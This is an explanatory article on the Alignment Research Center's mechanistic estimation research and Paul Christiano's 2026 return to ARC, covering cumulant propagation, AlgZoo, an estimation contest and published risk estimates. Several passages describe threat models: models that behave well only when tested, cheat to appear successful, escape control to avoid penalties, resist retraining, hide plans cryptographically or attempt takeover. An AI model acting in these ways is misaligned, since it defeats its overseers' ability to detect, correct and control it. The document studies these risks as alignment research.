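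The case for the principle is that when sampling reveals a pattern too strong to be chance, the network must have some structure that produces it, and π can describe that structure. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, and sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50 percent. If only the first ten bits affect the output, π can identify those bits, and G can check all 1,024 combinations.

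The same example shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If G has time for just 512 of the 1,024 combinations, it must count the rest as half ones and half zeros, and its error is only somewhat smaller than sampling's. But Neyman expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The principle's usefulness for safety depends on this expectation, which is still unconfirmed.

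### Even and odd numbers of prime factors

In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer illustrates the difference between the two kinds of estimate with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, as 4 = 2 × 2 does, and −1 if it has an odd number, as 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 does. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all these numbers.

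Suppose we check m = 1,000 of them and find 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. The values add up to 40.

| | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | sum of checked values / m | sum of checked values / 2³⁰ |
| Estimated average | 40 / 1,000 = 0.04 | 40 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.00000004 |
| Estimated share of even cases | 52% | 50.000002% |
| Assumption | The unchecked numbers are like the checked ones | Even and odd cases are equally common, and one number's value tells us nothing about another's |

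If the mechanistic assumptions are right, the true average is probably within a few hundred-thousandths of zero. An average of 1,000 random checks is typically off by about 0.03, and sampling would need about a billion checks to match the mechanistic estimate's accuracy. Mathematicians can prove that even and odd cases are about equally common. Winer says the second assumption is unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed.

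Wrong assumptions can make the mechanistic estimate far worse. For example, suppose we ask the same question about perfect squares only. There are 32,767 of them below 2³⁰, and 1,000 checks would all give +1, so sampling would correctly put the average at 1. The mechanistic formula would give 1,000 / 32,767, or about 0.03. The values agree because every prime factor of a square comes in a pair. Given this short explanation as advice, the estimator gives exactly 1 without any checks. ARC expects that, in general, when a mechanistic estimate fails badly, there is an argument that can be added to fix it.

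Under Winer's rule, an estimator can still choose at random what to examine, but it cannot assume that what it didn't examine looks the same. This matters for deception because a model may behave well on every input that people test and badly on others.

### Following averages through a network

ARC's best mechanistic estimates so far are for multilayer perceptrons, among the simplest neural networks. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied such networks with random weights and random inputs drawn from a bell curve. They wanted to estimate each output's average over all the inputs for one particular set of weights.

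Their method is cumulant propagation, ARC's 2022 technique for tracking averages, variances and covariances, applied one layer at a time. Suppose two inputs each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One neuron multiplies them by 3 and 4, and another by 4 and 3. Each sum has a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, and their covariance is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The neurons then replace negative sums with zero, and known formulas give each neuron an average output of 1.99 and a variance of 8.52, with a covariance of 8.05.

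A neuron in the next layer takes the first output and subtracts half the second. The result has an average of 1.00 and a variance of 2.60. If we treat the result as another bell curve and set its negative values to zero, we estimate an average of 1.26, but the true average is 1.04.

The estimate is too high because the sum isn't a bell curve. *Cumulants* are the series of quantities that begins with the average and the covariances. Those from the third order on measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve, so tracking more of them reduces this error. The error is also smaller in a wide network with random weights, because each neuron adds up hundreds of small, nearly unrelated contributions, and such sums are much closer to bell curves than the sum of two outputs in this example.

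Wu and colleagues choose a highest order, K, and proceed as follows:

1. They start with the cumulants of the inputs, which they know exactly.
2. At each set of weights, they combine the cumulants with the weights by exact rules.
3. Where negative sums become zero, they use a formula for the new cumulants and drop its smallest terms.
4. After the last layer, they read off the average.

The formula in the third step contains powers of the covariances between neurons. In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 0.06 at a width of 256, so its powers quickly become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues handle those terms separately instead of dropping them. When they removed this adjustment and a similar one, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

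With the adjustments, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. They proved that for networks of a fixed depth and high enough precision, the computing time grows as

n/ε² for cumulant propagation and n²/ε² for sampling

so at a width of 1,000 the advantage is roughly a thousandfold, apart from constant factors that depend on depth. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial to their sums. The experiments used the ordinary kind, which sets negatives to zero.

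### How it compares with sampling

In experiments at width 256, the method's advantage over sampling shrank as networks got deeper. For the same amount of arithmetic, the squared error of the best versions was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The researchers' code spends most of that time on small steps that add little to the count, though they expect better programming to fix this.

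Wu and colleagues got an encouraging result for safety on rare events. They estimated how often a neuron's sum would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, about a hundred times too rare for that many runs to catch reliably, the typical error was under 30 percent. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer still. In ARC's 2024 experiments on small language models, the method closest to ARC's own ideas had done worse than importance sampling, but the new experiments used random networks, which are much easier to analyse.

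ARC has also matched sampling on random versions of other problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists estimating the share of space on the required side of several random planes, the number of solutions to random logic puzzles, and a matrix quantity called the permanent.

ARC's results for trained networks are much more limited. By November 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. Wu and colleagues also used cumulant propagation to train a network eight neurons wide to copy a random one sixteen neurons wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest that the guarantees may weaken once the weights are no longer random.

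### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks meant as a test for anyone who hopes to fully understand large ones. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and do simple tasks. The task ARC studied longest was finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
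|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | A few calculations give an estimate that would take tens of thousands of sample runs |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | The estimate roughly matches sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | ARC can describe some of the neurons but has no estimate that competes with sampling |

ARC explained the smallest network by dividing all possible inputs into a few regions and checking them one by one. This fails for the largest network in the table because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so ARC looked for recognizable features there instead. One neuron, for example, tracks the largest number so far while leaving out a particular earlier number. This helps because the largest number left after removing the maximum from a list is the second-largest.

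Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that gets 99 percent accuracy, better than the trained one. But ARC could explain only 5 of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons this way, and the approximations introduced errors it couldn't account for. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection. Ordinary language models have millions of times as many weights as those networks, so this goal is the clearest evidence of how much work remains.

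### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC decided to improve its methods for random networks before returning to trained ones. It reasons that trained networks contain all the messiness of random ones plus the structure that training adds, so researchers who can't handle the messiness can't tell whether they have understood the structure. An ARC researcher wrote during the contest that if nobody can find adequate methods for random networks, "we want to learn sooner and give up on the project". The researcher didn't estimate how likely that was.

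In May 2026 ARC opened a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs programming competitions. Contestants write a program that reads a random network's weights and estimates each neuron's average output. The main score depends on the squared error in the last layer and on how much of a fixed computing budget the program uses. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use language models. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says that its own methods "break down as the depth grows", but that it strongly expects the best algorithms to be mechanistic.

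The networks in the warm-up round were 256 neurons wide and eight layers deep. The best entries seem to have combined third-order cumulant propagation with small trained networks that used its results. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the next round would use networks of the same width with 32 layers, and would offer four times the computing budget and $50,000 in prizes. Contrary to ARC's expectation, the best methods in that round "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

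The size of the gap comes from a less reliable source, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's summary of the entries that was written with help from a language model. It describes a team that entered both a sampling method and a mechanistic one. The sampling entry ran the network on 66,048 carefully spread input directions. The mechanistic entry had an error 77 percent lower than third-order cumulant propagation, but still scored about 18 times worse than the sampling entry. The team also used a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to help correct the sampling result, which reduced that result's error by about 18 percent.

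The conjecture that Wu and colleagues made about depth helps to explain the result. They think the error grows no faster than

(L/n)ᴷ

multiplied by a constant, where L is the number of hidden layers. The ratio L/n is 1/64 for the four-layer networks on which their method did well, and 1/8 for the networks in Phase 1. For Phase 2 the organizers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which brings the ratio back to 1/64. They did this partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, so a mechanistic winner in Phase 2 would say little about the conditions in which sampling won. That round, with another $100,000 in prizes, closed on 17 October 2026.

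The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a good mechanistic estimator exists, and one contest can't rule that out. But Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's expectation that such a method would win, at least when the network is deep relative to its width and contestants have only a few weeks.

### From estimates to training

ARC has not posted anything newer about its research than Winer's overview, which was still the latest entry on the Alignment Research Center's blog in November 2026. In it, he sets out how estimates could lead to an aligned model:

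1. Developers watch the model's training and detect new structure as it forms in the weights.
2. They turn this structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. They use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model might meet, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.
4. They train the model to lower that estimate.

The developers would not need to have seen a catastrophe. If the model learned, say, that a new chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the advice would record this, and the estimate would take it into account even if no person knew it. This is another route to what ARC wanted from ELK, since the estimate would use the model's knowledge without anyone having to put it into words.

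One of ARC's earlier critics pointed out that a deceptive AI could use cryptography to hide its plans from anyone who saw only the finished network. ARC's answer is that developers have to watch the plans form during training.

Neyman's version of the principle for trained networks allows the search for an explanation to take about as long as training. That would double the cost, which he calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe. That is far more than the 1 percent that Christiano thought a mildly concerned developer would pay.

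Much of the plan is still missing. ARC doesn't yet have even one interesting, fully understood example of turning structure into advice, and Winer says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Its work on anomaly detection is also mostly on hold.

ARC has spent very little time on real data, where nobody has an exact description of the inputs. No calculation can show how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so developers have to measure it. Winer thinks learning about the inputs from samples is acceptable because, unless somebody has poisoned the data, it hasn't been shaped to mislead anyone, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. In his simplest example, a quantity follows a bell curve with an unknown average. Developers could estimate the average from samples, then work out mechanistically how the model behaves over the whole curve.

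He thinks the most neglected part is the question of what to align the model to. The plan needs a mathematical rule that scores outcomes and distinguishes making the world good from persuading people that it is good. Winer expects it to be years before he can test techniques for this, which would be too late if Christiano's November 2026 forecast of an AI takeover is right.

### Matolcsi's objections

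David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of its plans. In the spring of 2025, before ARC published the matching sampling principle, he described three obstacles in a series of posts. As he understood it, his former colleagues gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, while he put it at about zero. He still thought the research might produce something useful along the way.

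He doubted that every surprising fact has a short explanation. ARC had looked at many famous theorems and could usually find a simple argument for them, but it found none for the Hadamard conjecture, a statement about grids of +1s and −1s that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected to be true. ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed a simple reason for it. He called this an awkward belief to build an alignment plan on.

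His greatest worry was *empirical regularities*, facts that a model picks up from its data and that nothing inside the model explains. After "Barack", a language model predicts "Obama" because that is what the data contained. An explanation of the model should treat this as given, but an explanation that also treats as given that the model "behaves nicely when asked" hasn't ruled out deception. He didn't see how to tell which regularities could be treated this way.

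He also thought that explaining everything might take too much computation. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity causes both. An automated search for good explanations might use all its computation rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to deception. To limit the search to what the model itself knows, developers would need to define what a model knows, and he thought such a definition might not even make sense. There was also a practical problem, since companies often continue training an existing model and ARC would have missed its early training.

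ARC's researchers gave several replies in 2025. One pointed out that gradient descent makes a similar choice without an explicit rule, since a model memorizes some facts and derives others. A good enough measure of explanations might make the same choices, in which case there would be no reason for it to treat deception as a basic fact. Matolcsi answered that ordinary training doesn't necessarily remove scheming, so copying its choices wouldn't guarantee that an explanation would expose scheming. Another researcher initially argued that even a limited theory of explanations would probably be useful, but later agreed that no realistic use could avoid the problem of regularities.

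By 2026 ARC aimed to find a single explanation of a network's structure, about as long as the network's weights, that would help answer any typical question about it. It had dropped its earlier plan to decide which of the network's calculations deserve an explanation. An estimator given more time would compute the unstructured details itself. ARC would accept without explanation only facts about outside data, and would prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model.

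This answers Matolcsi's objection about where to draw the line, but it makes the first task more ambitious. ARC now says it should be possible to calculate how much losing a queen hurts a chess-playing network's chances against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing as many games as the same amount of computation would allow. ARC acknowledged that its answers might be no more comforting than before, but said they were easier to prove wrong. It can't yet do the equivalent for the 432-weight network that looks for the second-largest of ten numbers.

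## Christiano's return to ARC in 2026

While ARC was developing the matching sampling principle, Christiano was working for the US government. He joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and was technical lead of both the institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to his website. The OpenAI Foundation reports that his work there included testing models for abilities that affect national security. This was closer to METR's work than to ARC's theoretical research. He still advises CAISI, but takes no part in its model evaluations or in anything related to OpenAI.

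Jacob Hilton ran ARC while Christiano was away. Winer wrote on ARC's blog in June 2026 that the last two public accounts of the agenda, by Hilton and Matolcsi, left out much of what ARC now considers central.

Christiano announced his return in *Returning to ARC*. He probably wrote it in the summer of 2026, since he refers to GPT-5.6 as a current model and doesn't mention his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which he announced on 9 September. He planned to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research, with Hilton as vice-president of research. ARC is still small and lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton.

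### How existing methods could fail

Christiano notes that AI systems already take unintended actions to succeed at a task or to appear to succeed. Developers can build situations that penalize this and train the model on them. The model may then stop misbehaving, or it may just try harder to avoid the penalty, and he thinks recent evidence has made the second outcome look more likely. A very capable model of this kind might escape human control so that it could cheat without being penalized. It would also have a reason to stop its developers from finding the problem and retraining it.

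A model with an ambitious long-term goal would worry him more, although it might look better behaved. Models already recognize when developers are testing them, so one whose goal was to be used as widely as possible would do well on every test. Training would then reward it and make it more capable without correcting its goal.

He sorts most current alignment research into three kinds and describes how each could fail.

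| Research | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Learning how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations, and adjusting the training | Very capable models may always learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details |
| Monitoring and restricting models so that an attempted takeover fails | People may be unable to recognize harmful behaviour even when someone points it out |
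| Detecting misalignment, by testing models or looking inside them | Developers may find the problem and have no repair that works |

Christiano guesses there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in November, summarized him as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. These views are compatible. Three approaches that each had an even chance of failing would all fail 12.5 percent of the time if their failures were independent, and 50 percent of the time if they always failed together. Christiano expects methods of the same kind to fail for similar reasons, so a figure between these two is reasonable.

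### What "break down" means

One commenter found the estimate confusing. Since current systems don't reliably do what people intend, the commenter didn't see how current methods worked at all, let alone on superintelligence. Christiano replied that a method breaks down when developers can't use it to get competitive work from an AI system "without having it take over". By this definition, a model that cheats on its tasks doesn't show that the methods have broken down. He thought that existing systems wouldn't take over, and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

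The commenter wasn't persuaded. They thought that most alignment work consists of building training tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique in use has a chance of scaling much further. They added that the latest security incidents had occurred at about the same rate in every developer's models, although the developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. If true, this is evidence that the techniques do little, but the commenter offered it as an impression, without figures.

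Christiano said he counted such training tasks as existing methods, along with training models on documents about their intended behaviour and having another AI monitor their work. He thought these methods were more likely to work than the commenter did, but didn't argue the point further. The commenter accepted that success by this route was not impossible.

If the commenter is right, existing methods are much more likely to break down than Christiano thinks, and a backup is more valuable. Christiano's more optimistic view weakens the case for ARC. He thinks existing methods could work in principle in 70 to 80 percent of futures, but that people might still lose control in those futures because developers apply the methods badly. He called this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC, and said that a technical person should by default try to reduce the risk in those futures.

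Another reader asked how he could expect so many failures and still put the total risk of an AI takeover at only 20 to 30 percent. He answered that even when existing methods fail, people can avoid a takeover by inventing new ones or by agreeing not to build AI they can't control. He called the match between the two percentages a bit of a coincidence.

### Why start before the methods fail

If existing methods break down, a delay would give researchers time to find something else. Christiano expects any delay to last months or years, not decades. He thinks it less likely than not that anyone could delay uncontrollable AI by four years, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He also expects it to be chaotic, with people occupied by immediate threats and AI systems still producing research that looks good but isn't reliable. Researchers who had already worked out a new approach would need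 less of that time.

Christiano doubts that watching the old methods fail would teach researchers how to replace them. He thinks a model that tries to hack the AI company Hugging Face to get its reward and one that tries to take over the US government could differ only in how capable they are. He had made a similar point in an essay arguing for work on prosaic alignment. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) dates that essay to 19 November 2016 and quotes his warning that people might build prosaic AI without learning anything that made alignment easier.

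Christiano thinks the essay describes the AI of 2026 well. Before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, he had written that developers might reach human-level AI by combining a large network with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and training it by trial and reward. But he now thinks he focused too much on inventing methods and underrated the scientific understanding of how training produces a model's behaviour. He believes the large majority of alignment research should pursue that understanding, so he recommends ARC's approach for only a small part of the field.

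### Two bets

Christiano calls ARC's approach "the most promising single backup plan". Other methods depend on developers finding some detail of training that improves a model's behaviour without making it much less capable. ARC's method, training a model against a mechanistic estimate of its behaviour, should work even if no such detail exists. A finding that capable models always end up pursuing reward would defeat much current research but not ARC's plan.

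The plan depends on two bets. The first is ARC's no-coincidence principle, that everything happens for a reason. Christiano thinks it is very likely true. He points out that when a simulation of billiard balls or a search program has surprised people, they have eventually understood why in essentially every case. Nobody can yet do this for large neural networks. A person can count how many random maths problems GPT-5.6 solves, but can't predict the number by analysing how the model works.

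The second bet, which he puts at less than even odds, is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated patterns, and he hopes it can find their explanations too. The history of mathematics is limited evidence for this, because mathematicians had to notice a pattern before they could study it, while gradient descent can build a pattern into a network without anyone noticing.

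A commenter said this sounded like a bet on P = NP, the claim that any problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The reply was that ARC might well fail, but that its success isn't really related to whether P = NP. ARC only needs a search for explanations that takes about as much computation as training the network did, not a fast solution to every such problem.

Suppose, for example, that the first bet has a 90 percent chance of being right and the second 45 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that both are right. Christiano gives ARC only about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. On these figures, ARC would succeed in about a quarter of the cases where both bets are right. Even with the right idea, its researchers would have to make the search automatic, apply it to models trained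 on real-world data, and finish in time.

### What an explanation could tell developers

One reader asked how anyone would use an explanation that people can't read. ARC replied that developers would ask for a number, such as the probability that an incident would look horribly wrong if people investigated it, and would never get the answer "the model is trying to take over". This number should rise sharply when the model starts a takeover attempt, because the explanation has to include whatever makes a bad outcome more likely. The number wouldn't rise for a takeover that investigators would fail to notice.

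Another commenter doubted that the weights contain what developers need. Whether an action is helpful or manipulative also depends on what people wanted and on the circumstances, and the commenter thought no analysis of the network alone could settle that. ARC is now working only on quantities it can define exactly. It hopes to later define something like a diamond as whatever causes a certain pattern in people's observations, but ARC said in its reply that the thinking on this was "far from a complete story". Even if both bets succeed, ARC will still have to solve part of the problem it posed with the diamond vault in 2021.

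### The arithmetic of a small chance

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce takeover risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20 to 19.6 percent. That is 0.4 percentage points, or 2 percent of the risk. Let *a* be the share of ARC's 10 percent chance of success that depends on its doing the work now, and *r* the share of takeover risk that success would remove. Then

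0.10 × a × r ≤ 0.02, so a × r ≤ 0.2

The product could be lower than 0.2 because his 2 percent also includes smaller benefits of the work. If success removed half the risk, *a* could be at most 0.4, and the chance of success without ARC's present work would be at least 6 percent. If success removed 80 percent of the risk, *a* could be at most 0.25.

This is much less than a quick calculation suggests. A 25 percent chance that existing methods fail and a 10 percent chance that ARC succeeds give 2.5 percent of futures in which ARC has a working method when people need one. But some of those futures would have avoided a takeover anyway, and in others someone would have found the method without ARC's present work. If a takeover followed 40 percent of breakdowns, and 40 percent of ARC's chance of success depended on its present work, the gain would be

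0.25 × 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points, the same as in Christiano's example.

He argues that this is still a very good return for a small group. If 50 separate projects each removed 2 percent of the remaining risk, a 20 percent risk would fall to about 7 percent. However, he didn't show how he arrived at his figures, and he published them while recruiting staff, so he had a reason to make the project look worthwhile. He also chose ARC because he thinks the field undervalues this kind of work, a reason that doesn't depend on how hard alignment is.

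### Why the odds don't match

In September, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year at 4 percent in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by mid-November his figure for a takeover was closer to 10 percent.

| When | What the number refers to | Figure |
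|---|---|---|
| *Returning to ARC* | Existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% |
| *Returning to ARC* | AI takeover, with no time limit | roughly the same |
| *Returning to ARC* | ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time | about 10% |
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% |
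| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year if developers don't slow down | about 33% |

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover from a lecture in Toronto that month. In a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

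ARC's 10 percent is much lower than the 25 to 50 percent chance Christiano gave in 2021 of finding a worst-case strategy, but the estimates are for different things. The 2021 figure was for a method that survives criticism on paper, while the new one is for software that works on trained models by a deadline. A good idea could pass the first test and miss the deadline. His 50 percent for ELK in December 2021 was the chance that a worst-case solution exists. These numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether he has become more pessimistic about the theory.

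Christiano attributed the rise in the one-year risk between September and November to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Both concern the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of alignment. Faster progress gives ARC less time, so it should lower the 10 percent chance he gave the project earlier in the year, unless better AI tools speed up ARC's own work by as much. ARC was hiring an engineer to automate its research as quickly as possible.

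The pause Christiano called for in November would last until developers could protect their training algorithms from theft. Constantin reports that Christiano thought this would take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12 months. The pause would also give ARC more time, but he gave security as the reason for it.

### How he would learn that ARC had failed

Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. They can test a specific technical claim on small networks, such as those in ARC's AlgZoo collection. ARC said in the comments that it was prepared to give up on a method if the compute it needed grew faster than the compute needed for training. Continued failure on the small networks would also be a sign to stop.

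Others can try the AlgZoo networks too. One commenter claimed to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-weight network from its weights alone, and reported that the calculation and sampling both gave 0.953019. Sampling would need about 180 billion runs to be reliable to that many digits, so the two numbers may have come from the same sample of inputs, in which case the calculation would not count as an explanation. The commenter had kept the code private but offered to show it to ARC.

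Six to twelve months is short for a research programme, but Christiano thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If superintelligence did arrive that soon, ARC might not learn that its approach had failed until it was too late to try another.
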